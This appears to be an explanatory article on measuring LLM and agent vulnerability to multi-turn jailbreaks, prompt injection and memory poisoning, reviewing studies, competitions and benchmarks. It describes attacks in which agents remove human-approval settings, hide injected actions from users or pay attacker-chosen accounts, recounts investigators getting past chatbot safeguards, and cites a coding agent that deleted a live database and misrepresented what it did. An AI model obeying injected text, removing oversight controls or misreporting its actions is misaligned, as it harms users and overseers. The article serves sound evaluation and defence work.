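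What a success rate measures depends on which attempts are allowed and how their results are combined. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, another older model, one jailbreak method went from leading another, 64% to 32%, to trailing it, 16% to 66%. Some researchers count a goal as reached only if *every* attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this stricter definition to measure how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time. The label "success rate over ten attempts" could refer to either figure.

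Accuracy depends on the requests used as goals as well as on the judge, whose errors may differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 forbidden requests used in an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded on the first attempt without any jailbreak. One reason was that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, so answering the other nine would have made a model look less safe without clearly breaking that policy.

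Even a well-matched comparison needs enough data. If one version of the bank's assistant fails in 23 of 100 independent conversations and another fails in 15 of 100, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 19 percentage points, so the second version may be no safer. Low failure rates require much larger samples. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 requests per model.

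The attacker's instructions have to match too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing only the instructions to an automated attacker changed both the attacks it wrote and the harms it uncovered. So new instructions need the same side-by-side test as a new attacking model.

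## Finding out whether the conversation itself causes the failure

Models usually fail more often over a long conversation than in reply to a single message. The remedy depends on the reason. If attackers succeed because they can keep trying, an operator can limit retries. If a model's earlier concessions make it more likely to fail, its developers have to train it to recover from them.

### Four explanations and their controls

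Suppose a customer needs ten messages to get the bank's assistant to write a letter that impersonates the bank. This conversation differs from a single request in four ways, and each could explain the failure.

The customer had ten attempts instead of one, which makes at least one unsafe reply more likely even if no message affects the next. To control for this, evaluators can compare conversations against separate single messages, using the same number of queries for each. MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.) showed how much a difference in budget can change a success rate.

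The assistant also had more text to process, and it may give its instructions less weight when thousands of words separate them from the latest message. To test this, the evaluator puts harmless exchanges of the same total length, such as a discussion of mortgage rates, before the final message.

The assistant's own replies became part of the text it was continuing, so having written a sample paragraph may have made it more likely to write the rest of the letter. To test this, the evaluator can keep the customer's messages and either replace the assistant's concessions with refusals of similar length or delete them. The edited conversation still has to make sense. For example, a request to shorten the second paragraph doesn't follow naturally from a refusal.

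Finally, the customer may have divided the goal among messages that each look harmless. As a control, the evaluator can send the final message alone in a new chat. If the reply is just as harmful, the earlier messages were unnecessary. If the reply is harmless, the evaluator can send every message in its own chat and have the judge read the combined answers. If the answers together form a usable letter, the customer succeeded by dividing the goal, and the attack did not depend on the assistant's memory of the conversation.

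The table gives invented results for this example, with 100 trials of each test.

| Test | Explanation tested | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, any of ten replies | | 45% |
| Ten separate chats, any of ten replies | More attempts | 15% |
| Full conversation, last reply only | | 40% |
| Last message after harmless filler | More text | 6% |
| Last message after refusals instead of concessions | Earlier concessions | 12% |
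| Last message alone | Some earlier history needed | 5% |

In this example, ten separate attempts explain only part of the 45%, and filler makes almost no difference. Removing the concessions lowers the rate for the last reply from 40% to 12%, a drop of 28 percentage points (95% interval about 16 to 40), so the concessions are the main cause. The comparison also requires a judge that is equally accurate on short and long records.

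### Salmani and Lewis's 101-message conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations far beyond the usual three to ten turns. They tested the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI), Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) and Gemma 4 26B (Google). Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the target model, with different instructions, then played a user who kept pursuing the request. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

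The researchers measure *depth* in messages, not turns. The opening request has depth 0, the first reply has depth 1, and the attacker's next message has depth 2, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

The short test used ten complete trees of conversations for each model and request. In each tree, the target wrote two replies to the opening request, the attacker wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until there were 2,048 replies at depth 11. A complete tree of depth 101 would be impossibly large, so the long test used 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies.

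| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, Llama's share of safe replies fell by 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 21 over the next 45.

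More attempts alone can't explain this. If each reply were an independent attempt, more replies would make at least one failure more likely, but the fifty-first reply would be safe as often as the first.

The decline still doesn't show that a target that has held out so far becomes more likely to give in, because the conversations continued after a failure. Suppose a target's hazard, its risk of a first failure, stays at 2% for each reply, and the target complies every time after that failure. The share of safe replies would still fall from 98% at the first reply to about 36% at the fifty-first ($0.98^{51}$). The measured decline is steeper at first and flatter later than in this example, so a constant hazard with permanent compliance does not fit, but a falling hazard might. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing the turn at which each conversation first failed. Salmani and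 Lewis recommend that evaluations consider this, as well as whether models recover after partly complying.

Llama Guard also rated the attacker's messages, and it labelled more of them as safe over time while the target's replies continued to get worse. The wording of the latest message therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline, which suggests that the earlier conversation matters. But a harmless-looking message, such as "Now make it more specific", can still advance a harmful goal and may even be the most damaging message in the conversation.

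Several features of the design weaken the result:

- **One judge.** No person or second classifier checked Llama Guard's labels. As a conversation fills with harmful text, the classifier may become more likely to flag the next reply whatever it contains, which would look like a decline in safety. Errors can also differ between targets. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, found that an earlier Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of harmless replies from one model and 2.4% from another.
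- **The same model in both roles.** Salmani and Lewis chose this so that neither side would be more capable. But if Gemma gives in more often than Llama, it may be a less safe target or a more persuasive attacker. They do not try to rank the models, and the design would not allow it.
- **Only two requests.** At depth 101, each model's results on the two requests differ by 10 to 22 points, so other requests could give quite different results.
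- **Few independent starting points.** The first-reply rates from the short test rest on 20 replies each, two from each tree, so a measured 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. The 2,048 replies at the end of a tree also descend from the same two first replies, so they are far from independent.

Salmani and Lewis say that their experiment does not isolate a cause, because conversation depth, the attacker's messages and the target's earlier replies all change together. The decline is large enough that something about the conversation probably matters, and the persistence of early concessions is a good candidate. Replacing the first unsafe reply with a refusal and continuing from there would show how much of the decline depends on that reply.

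### Separate tests at one, three, five and seven turns

CompanionSafe, the test of AI companions by Liao and colleagues, deliberately varied conversation length. They wrote 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a situation designed to invite a particular kind of harmful behaviour. They ran every setting on each of ten models as separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing the user. The share of unsafe conversations, averaged over the models, rose from 9.80% at one turn to 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven.

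A conversation counted as unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour anywhere in it, so longer conversations gave it more opportunities to fail. If every turn had an independent 9.80% chance of failure, seven turns would give a failure rate of 51%, far above the measured 28%. The same calculation also overpredicts the seven-turn rate for nine of the ten models individually. For the tenth, MiniMax-M3, the predicted rate is 17.0% and the measured rate is 18.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The extra turns alone could therefore account for the whole increase.

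Of the failures in seven-turn conversations, 16% began in the first turn, 40% in turns 2 and 3, 28% in turns 4 and 5, and 16% in turns 6 and 7. Combining these shares with the average failure rate gives approximate hazards:

| Turns | Safe so far | First failures | Hazard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 95.4% | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 84.1% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 76.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

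The hazard rises slightly after the first turn and then falls, so later turns do not appear more dangerous than early ones. The fall may be partly due to averaging over the models. The weaker models fail early, so the conversations that reach later turns are mostly with stronger models. The average could therefore fall even if the risk for a particular model stayed constant or rose.

The tests also differed in the first turn, when only about 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations became unsafe, less than half the 9.80% failure rate of the one-turn conversations. Perhaps the simulated user started more gently when it had more turns, or the judge was less likely to call the first reply unsafe when worse ones followed. If the simulated user did start more gently, the tests differed in its behaviour as well as in length. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the simulated user the same instructions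 every time and cutting the conversation off at different points.

### Pre-written conversations and repeated tries

Song and colleagues wrote the conversations in MultiBreak in advance. The dataset contains 10,389 scripts of two to six messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. The attacker sends the messages in order, whatever the target replies, so a successful attack can't have depended on learning from those replies.

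The researchers ran each script up to ten times against five models, restarting the conversation each time without changing the script. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% of scripts succeeded on one try, 66.5% within five and 77.9% within ten, nearly triple the rate for one try.

Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single-message attacks that a separate program, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single messages worked least, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

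The comparison changes more than the number of turns. Different programs wrote the two sets of attacks, and one may be better at writing them. The researchers also selected scripts that had already worked against a group of test models, and the single messages may not have been selected this way. The six-turn scripts have different goals from the two-turn scripts, so part of the trend may be due to the goals. Because the scripts are fixed, it would be easy to run a closer control that sends only the last message of each script, or sends that message after harmless filler.

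The choice of judge matters at least as much as length. With Llama Guard as the judge, the one-try success rate on the DeepSeek model was 83.3%, more than three times the rate with GPT-4o-mini. When people labelled a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies, their labels matched Llama Guard's on 77% and GPT-4o-mini's on only 13%. Llama Guard's agreement with people was still poor after correcting for chance (kappa of 0.15), because most of the replies were unsafe and it also flagged many of the harmless ones.

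### Deleting the start of an attack

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested directly how much of the history an attack needs. They took successful conversations, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that gets the attack as far as it got originally:

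$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\big\{k:\ \tilde v_k\ge v-\epsilon\big\}$$

Here $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde v_k$ is the score when the attacker sends only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop that still counts as a recovery. If a five-message attack works again with only its last two messages, its effective horizon is 2, or 0.4 of its length.

The researchers ran XTeaming and TROJail, which uses a model trained to attack, on 200 harmful goals, with at most five turns per attack. In successful two-turn attacks, the horizon averaged 0.73 of the full length for XTeaming and 0.68 for TROJail. This ratio can only be 0.5 or 1 in a two-turn attack, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% of these XTeaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones. Longer attacks needed 50% to 60% of their messages on average. A larger run with 1,500 goals produced 111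 successful five-turn attacks, with an average ratio of 0.51.

Some multi-turn attacks therefore still work when condensed into one message. In these cases the conversation helped the attacker find a message that worked, but the target fails without the earlier messages too. The results of *ADVERSA* fit this explanation, since three of its four jailbreaks came in the first round, when there was no history to exploit. But for many of the longer attacks the last message alone was not enough, so some recent history mattered.

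The method shows that a shorter sequence can work, but not that it works as often as the full one. Suppose the last message alone succeeds 30% of the time and the full sequence 90%. An evaluator who replays the last message once has a 30% chance of concluding that it was enough, even though the history triples the chance of success. The evaluator should replay each length many times and compare the success rates. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would make their estimates more robust.

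Their experiment also doesn't show what the remaining history contributes. When an attack needs its last three messages, the first two may have won concessions, supplied part of the goal or established a role for the target to play. The target can make new concessions because it writes new replies each time. To tell these possibilities apart, evaluators need to keep the attacker's messages and edit only the target's replies.

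### Commercial models

AI companies now report multi-turn results for their own models, though mostly as comparisons with earlier versions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests and gave fewer failed and borderline replies on a new multi-turn test about elections. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", based on offline tests and jailbreak attempts by internal and external testers.

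The Mythos result shows that performance can get worse on single requests without a matching change in conversations, so a developer has to test both. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the conversation, because they change the model and not the preceding messages.

For *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network equipment company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from other companies, including Google, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters that finished products use. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against some of the models.

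| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The Amazon models did much better in conversations than on single prompts, so conversations do not always make models less safe. A third Amazon model, Nova Micro, improved by 34 points. The most likely reason for these improvements is that the two tests used different attacks. The single prompts used set techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacker adapted its messages and used strategies such as gradual escalation and role-play. A model may resist one set of attacks but not the other for reasons unrelated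 to the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their design as "comparative rather than causal", and the table supports that caution because some models did better in conversations and others did worse.

The multi-turn rate also uses a different unit of measurement from the ones used elsewhere. It is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 in each. The share of conversations with at least one success would usually be higher.

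One comparison in the report changes only whether reasoning is switched on. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and its single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. This is good evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it again doesn't show whether the conversation itself causes the failure.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier Cisco study by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), covered eight open-weight models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the single-turn rates. The later exceptions were all Amazon's closed models, so someone who read only the earlier study could easily have concluded that conversations always raise the risk.

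### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan an attack, two with an explosive device and two on the electrical grid. Each test took less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of content and account suspensions, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

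In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, Brinsa (2026) adds that the investigators' pre-written opening prompts failed on all four platforms, and that the investigators succeeded with follow-ups improvised from each system's answers. This shows that a refusal at the start is weak evidence of how a conversation will end. The follow-ups gave the investigators more attempts, more information about the target and a longer conversation history all at once, and four tests without a comparison group can't separate the effects of these.

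Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. If the other 322 were acceptable individually, the useful information may have been spread across many of them, as would happen if the investigators had split their goal into harmless-looking questions. But the three failures could have contained most of what mattered. To tell which, experts would have to judge whether the other 322 replies alone amount to a workable plan.

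### Which explanation each result supports

| Evidence | Best-supported explanation | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | Earlier messages and concessions | Edited history, and a second judge |
| Liao and colleagues | More attempts | Equal numbers of separate one-turn attempts |
| Song and colleagues, repeated runs | More attempts | None for this effect |
| Song and colleagues, scripts against single messages | Undecided | The last message of the same script |
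| Wei and colleagues | More attempts that learn from replies, plus some recent history | Repeated replays, and edited replies |
| Conley and Chang | Undecided | The same attacks in both tests |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Undecided | Any change to the history alone |
| GAO | More attempts, perhaps with a divided goal | Fresh chats with the same number of messages |

For conversations of up to about seven turns, the best-supported explanation is that the attacker gets more attempts, especially when the attacker can learn from each one. The evidence that the conversation history itself contributes to failure is strongest in Salmani and Lewis's much longer conversations, where the failure rate of individual replies rose. In Wei and colleagues' replays, many short attacks also needed more than the last message to succeed.

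None of these experiments used harmless filler, so they did not test the effect of conversation length alone. The attacks that Wei and colleagues replayed had at most five turns, too few for length to matter much, but it could matter a great deal by the fifty-first reply in Salmani and Lewis's test. Salmani and Lewis could test this by adding one condition, in which fifty harmless exchanges precede the original request. If the model then refused as reliably as it did at the start, length alone would not explain the decline.

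## Testing agents that can act through tools

The experiments on conversation history scored what models wrote. An agent can also fail through its actions, and its replies may not show it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an attacker's instructions, and the assistant follows them by marking an email about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. The user would miss the deadline, and a judge that read only the summary would find nothing wrong.

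### Malicious users and injected instructions

The attack on the email assistant is a prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. Because the user is the victim here and not the attacker, the agent should respond differently. It should refuse a user who asks for help with fraud, but if a stranger's email contains the same request, it should ignore the request and finish the user's task. An agent that stops work altogether has therefore only partly succeeded.

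Two early test collections cover these threats separately. AgentDojo (2024), which Nasr and colleagues used in their re-tests, covers prompt injection, and AgentHarm (2025) covers direct misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful. A model can improve against one threat without improving against the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

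The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the conversation. A changed file or a stored memory may cause harm weeks later, in a session that contains no attack.

### A sandbox test, step by step

A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of a working environment, where an agent can do no real damage. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, use a simulated office folder and give the agent three tools, for listing, reading and writing files. One of their scenarios involves a company that requires a person to approve each new release of a machine learning model. The test runs as follows:

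1. A program sets up the initial state. It creates a fresh folder, including a settings file that requires human approval, and cuts off network access.
2. A simulated employee gives the agent ordinary tasks, such as explaining the approval process and raising a test-coverage threshold from 80% to 90%. These show whether the agent can do the work at all.
3. The evaluator has already written the attacker's goal as a condition on the file: the approval setting is "false", or the approval stage is missing.
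4. The employee mentions a deadline and then asks for a change that would remove the approval requirement. The program records every tool call and saves the state of the folder before and after each turn.
5. The evaluator's program compares the file with the condition. If the file has changed but fixed rules can't settle the matter, a language model compares the two versions. It sees the condition but not the agent's reply. The result is unsafe, blocked or unclear.

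The user is the attacker in this scenario. To test prompt injection instead, the evaluator would keep the employee's requests legitimate and put the attacker's text in a file or a tool's output.

The full test has 157 scenarios, 22 of which contain no attack. The table gives results for nine models. The third column gives the attack success rate if every unclear case is counted as unsafe, and the last shows how often the agent changed a file when an ordinary request called for it.

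| Model | Unsafe | Unsafe or unclear | Ordinary changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 92.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 46.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 30.8% | 91.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 46.5% | 83.6% |
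| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 42.9% | 65.0% |

Overall, 44.4% of attacks succeeded and another 20% were unclear. Bisconti and colleagues count unclear cases as failed attacks, which puts Claude Haiku 4.5 first. If all the unclear attacks had succeeded, GPT-5.3 Codex would be first by a wide margin. Ranking the leading models would require examining the unclear files.

Attacks succeeded in an average of 93.3% of scenarios about loss of human control, such as the one with the approval setting. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 80% of them. Judging by the results, each model faced only about ten such scenarios, but the pattern is consistent across all nine models. A request to edit an approval rule looks like routine administration, which may be why models that resist other attacks carry it out.

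### What a check of the state can miss

Checking the state gives firmer evidence than a judge's reading because it does not depend on how the agent describes its work. A check of whether the approval setting is "false" gives the same result each time it is run on the same file. An agent's own account can be wrong. For example, Bisconti and colleagues cite reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze and then misrepresented some of what it had done.

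Some evaluations of agents still rely on a judge. Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, tested an agent that retrieves satellite images. An attacking model tried over several turns to make it produce malformed or excessive requests to the image catalogue, and a language model scored each reply from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.09 and the median was 0, but a few attacks reached 1.0. These rare, complete failures are the important result, and the average alone doesn't show them. Since the agent writes its requests in a fixed format, a program could check many of them directly.

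A check of the final state has several blind spots of its own:

- Leaked information. If an agent reads a salary file and quotes it to an outsider, every file stays the same. The evaluator also has to inspect replies, outgoing messages and tool calls. The sandbox in *Boiling the Frog* has no network access, so it can't test whether an agent sends data to an outside address.
- Harm from several permitted actions. For the bank's payment limit, the condition has to cover the day's total.
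- Temporary changes. An agent could switch off a safeguard, act, and switch it back on. Saving the state after every turn catches some of these cases, and a log of tool calls catches more.
- Blocked attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that runs a vending business in its developer's office. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit what it can do, so the developer measures attempted actions as well as outcomes.
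- Harm that nobody anticipated. The check finds only the conditions that the evaluator wrote down.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore combine two checks in most of their scenarios. A program checks for the harmful tool call, and a language model judges whether the reply hides it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply was judged to hide the action in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported attack success rate of 8.5%. An operator worried about irreversible payments would want the 16% figure, because a user may be unable to reverse a transfer even after noticing it.

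### Public competitions

The largest tests of agents have been public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company, in partnership with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held that spring. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Automated judges initially decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and experts handled appeals.

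Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and injections through outside data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions alone, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods and one group of scenarios had no results for injections. But a gap this large suggests that testing an agent only against malicious users would miss much of its risk.

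The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One query per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries produced them in nearly all scenarios for most models. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates apply to an attacker who has a good collection of attacks rather than to a typical attacker.

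Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition that covered only prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios involving office tools, programming and control of a computer screen. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from someone who sends a single malicious email, while the count of scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

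Participants had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often. The agent also acted for only one turn, so the competition did not test attackers who adapt to an agent's responses during a conversation.

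The researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators will therefore learn little about a strong model by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones.

Newer models do better on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results:

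| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 38%. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that the model's failures cluster in certain scenarios. An operator might therefore gain more by finding and fixing those than by limiting retries everywhere.

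The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.3% in similar scenarios. At that rate, an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day could fail often if many of them contained attacks.

### Testing across sessions

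A test may need to cover more than one session. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered prompt logs from criminals' computers. The criminals had split their work across sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful.

Memory also lets an attack carry over from one session to another. As *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out, AgentDojo measures an injection's effect within the session where the agent reads it. A test of memory must also check whether the agent stores the attacker's text and acts on it later.

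*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) follows 310 such cases from start to finish. In one, a supplier's PDF contains a temporary payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. Each case has three stages. The agent first does a task that exposes it to the attacker's content. The researchers then make two copies of the resulting memory. They give the agent an ordinary task that might trigger the harm, using one copy, and ask it to clean up the other. An attack counts as successful only if the harm appears in the records of a simulated service, such as a mail server, and not if the agent merely claims to have acted.

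The researchers tested 24 combinations of model, memory system and agent software. The average results, as shares of all cases, were:

| Stage reached | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content stored | 84.2% |
| Recalled in the later task | 76.1% |
| Influenced the agent's decision | 53.7% |
| Harm recorded | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes when the agent decides whether to act on what it has recalled. Language models still judge most of these stages, using stored records as evidence. On a set of 500 records, the judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% and with another on 92%. The test starts once the attacker's content has reached the agent, so the 50.3% doesn't account for the difficulty of getting it there.

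Cleaning up was also unreliable. Agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required harmless memories in only 56.1%. A test that checked only for removal would not detect the lost memories.

No memory system was safest in every setup. With the model MiniMax-M3, replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack success rate from 41.3% to 33.9% in one agent program but raised it from 34.8% to 48.7% in another. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact combination of model, memory system and agent program that the operator plans to use.

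*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how long one injection keeps working. It joins AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each task starts a new conversation, but the agent's memory carries over between them. The attacker's text appears once, usually in the first session, and every later request is ordinary. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences, with attack text tuned to each memory system.

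| Memory system | Attack succeeds in first session | Succeeds in any later session | Later tasks affected | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 71.0% | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 81.4% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.0% | 71.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% | 74.2% |

A one-session test of the agent with Graphiti would have measured a 4.3% success rate, although the attack succeeded later in 30.1% of sequences. Part of the difference is that there were seven or eight later tasks on average, each another chance for the attack to succeed. But the share of individual later tasks affected was also higher than the first-session rate for all five systems. Much of this is because the text was tuned for later sessions. With untuned text, the first-session rate was the higher of the two.

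Tests that start with an empty memory can also be misleading. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations before a longer set of mixed tasks, the attack affected fewer later tasks with every memory system. With Letta, which had been the most affected, it never succeeded in a later session. With Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of the sequences included at least one affected task. An operator needs both figures because the first measures the risk in a single task and the second measures the chance that one injection eventually causes harm.

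### Reporting attacks and ordinary work together

Suppose a defence reduces the share of attacks that succeed against an agent from 30% to 5%, but also reduces the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes from 90% to 40%. A developer who reported only the attack results could say that the defence cuts successful attacks by five sixths, without mentioning that the agent now fails at most ordinary tasks.

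Some of the apparent protection comes from the agent doing less. If an undefended agent stopped at random on five of every nine tasks it would otherwise have carried out, it would complete 40% of ordinary tasks, and attacks would succeed about 13% of the time ($30\%\times 4/9$). The defence lowers the attack success rate by 25 percentage points, and about 17 of those could come from inactivity alone. Only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the defence blocks attacks more than it blocks ordinary work.

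Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, then 100,000 tasks include 100 attacks. The defence prevents 25 of them, but the agent completes about 50,000 fewer tasks, or 2,000 fewer for each attack prevented. That might be acceptable if a successful attack could empty a company's account, but not if it could only misfile an email.

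Bisconti and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran GPT-5.3 Codex in different agent software. Its attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, which would have been the lowest in their test. But the agent rarely changed a file, even when an ordinary request called for it, and its score on their combined measure of safety and usefulness fell from 68.5% to 0.6%.

That measure, the *Safe Agency Score*, subtracts the share of attacks that caused an unsafe change from the share of ordinary requests that led to a change. It then multiplies the result by the success rate on ordinary tasks. An agent that does nothing scores zero, but the score gives one percentage point of lost work the same weight as one point of attack success. A bank and a calendar app should not use the same weights, so evaluators should publish the separate rates alongside any combined score.

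The choice is often less clear-cut than in these examples. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares two defences on MT-AgentRisk, which tests agents over several turns. Without either defence, attacks succeeded 84% of the time. ToolShield, which gives the agent fixed safety guidelines, reduced this to 55%, with a usefulness score of 91%. The paper's own defence, DART, reduced it to 25%, with a usefulness score of 85%. Most operators would probably accept a usefulness score six points lower in exchange for an attack success rate 30 points lower, but they need both measures for each defence to decide.

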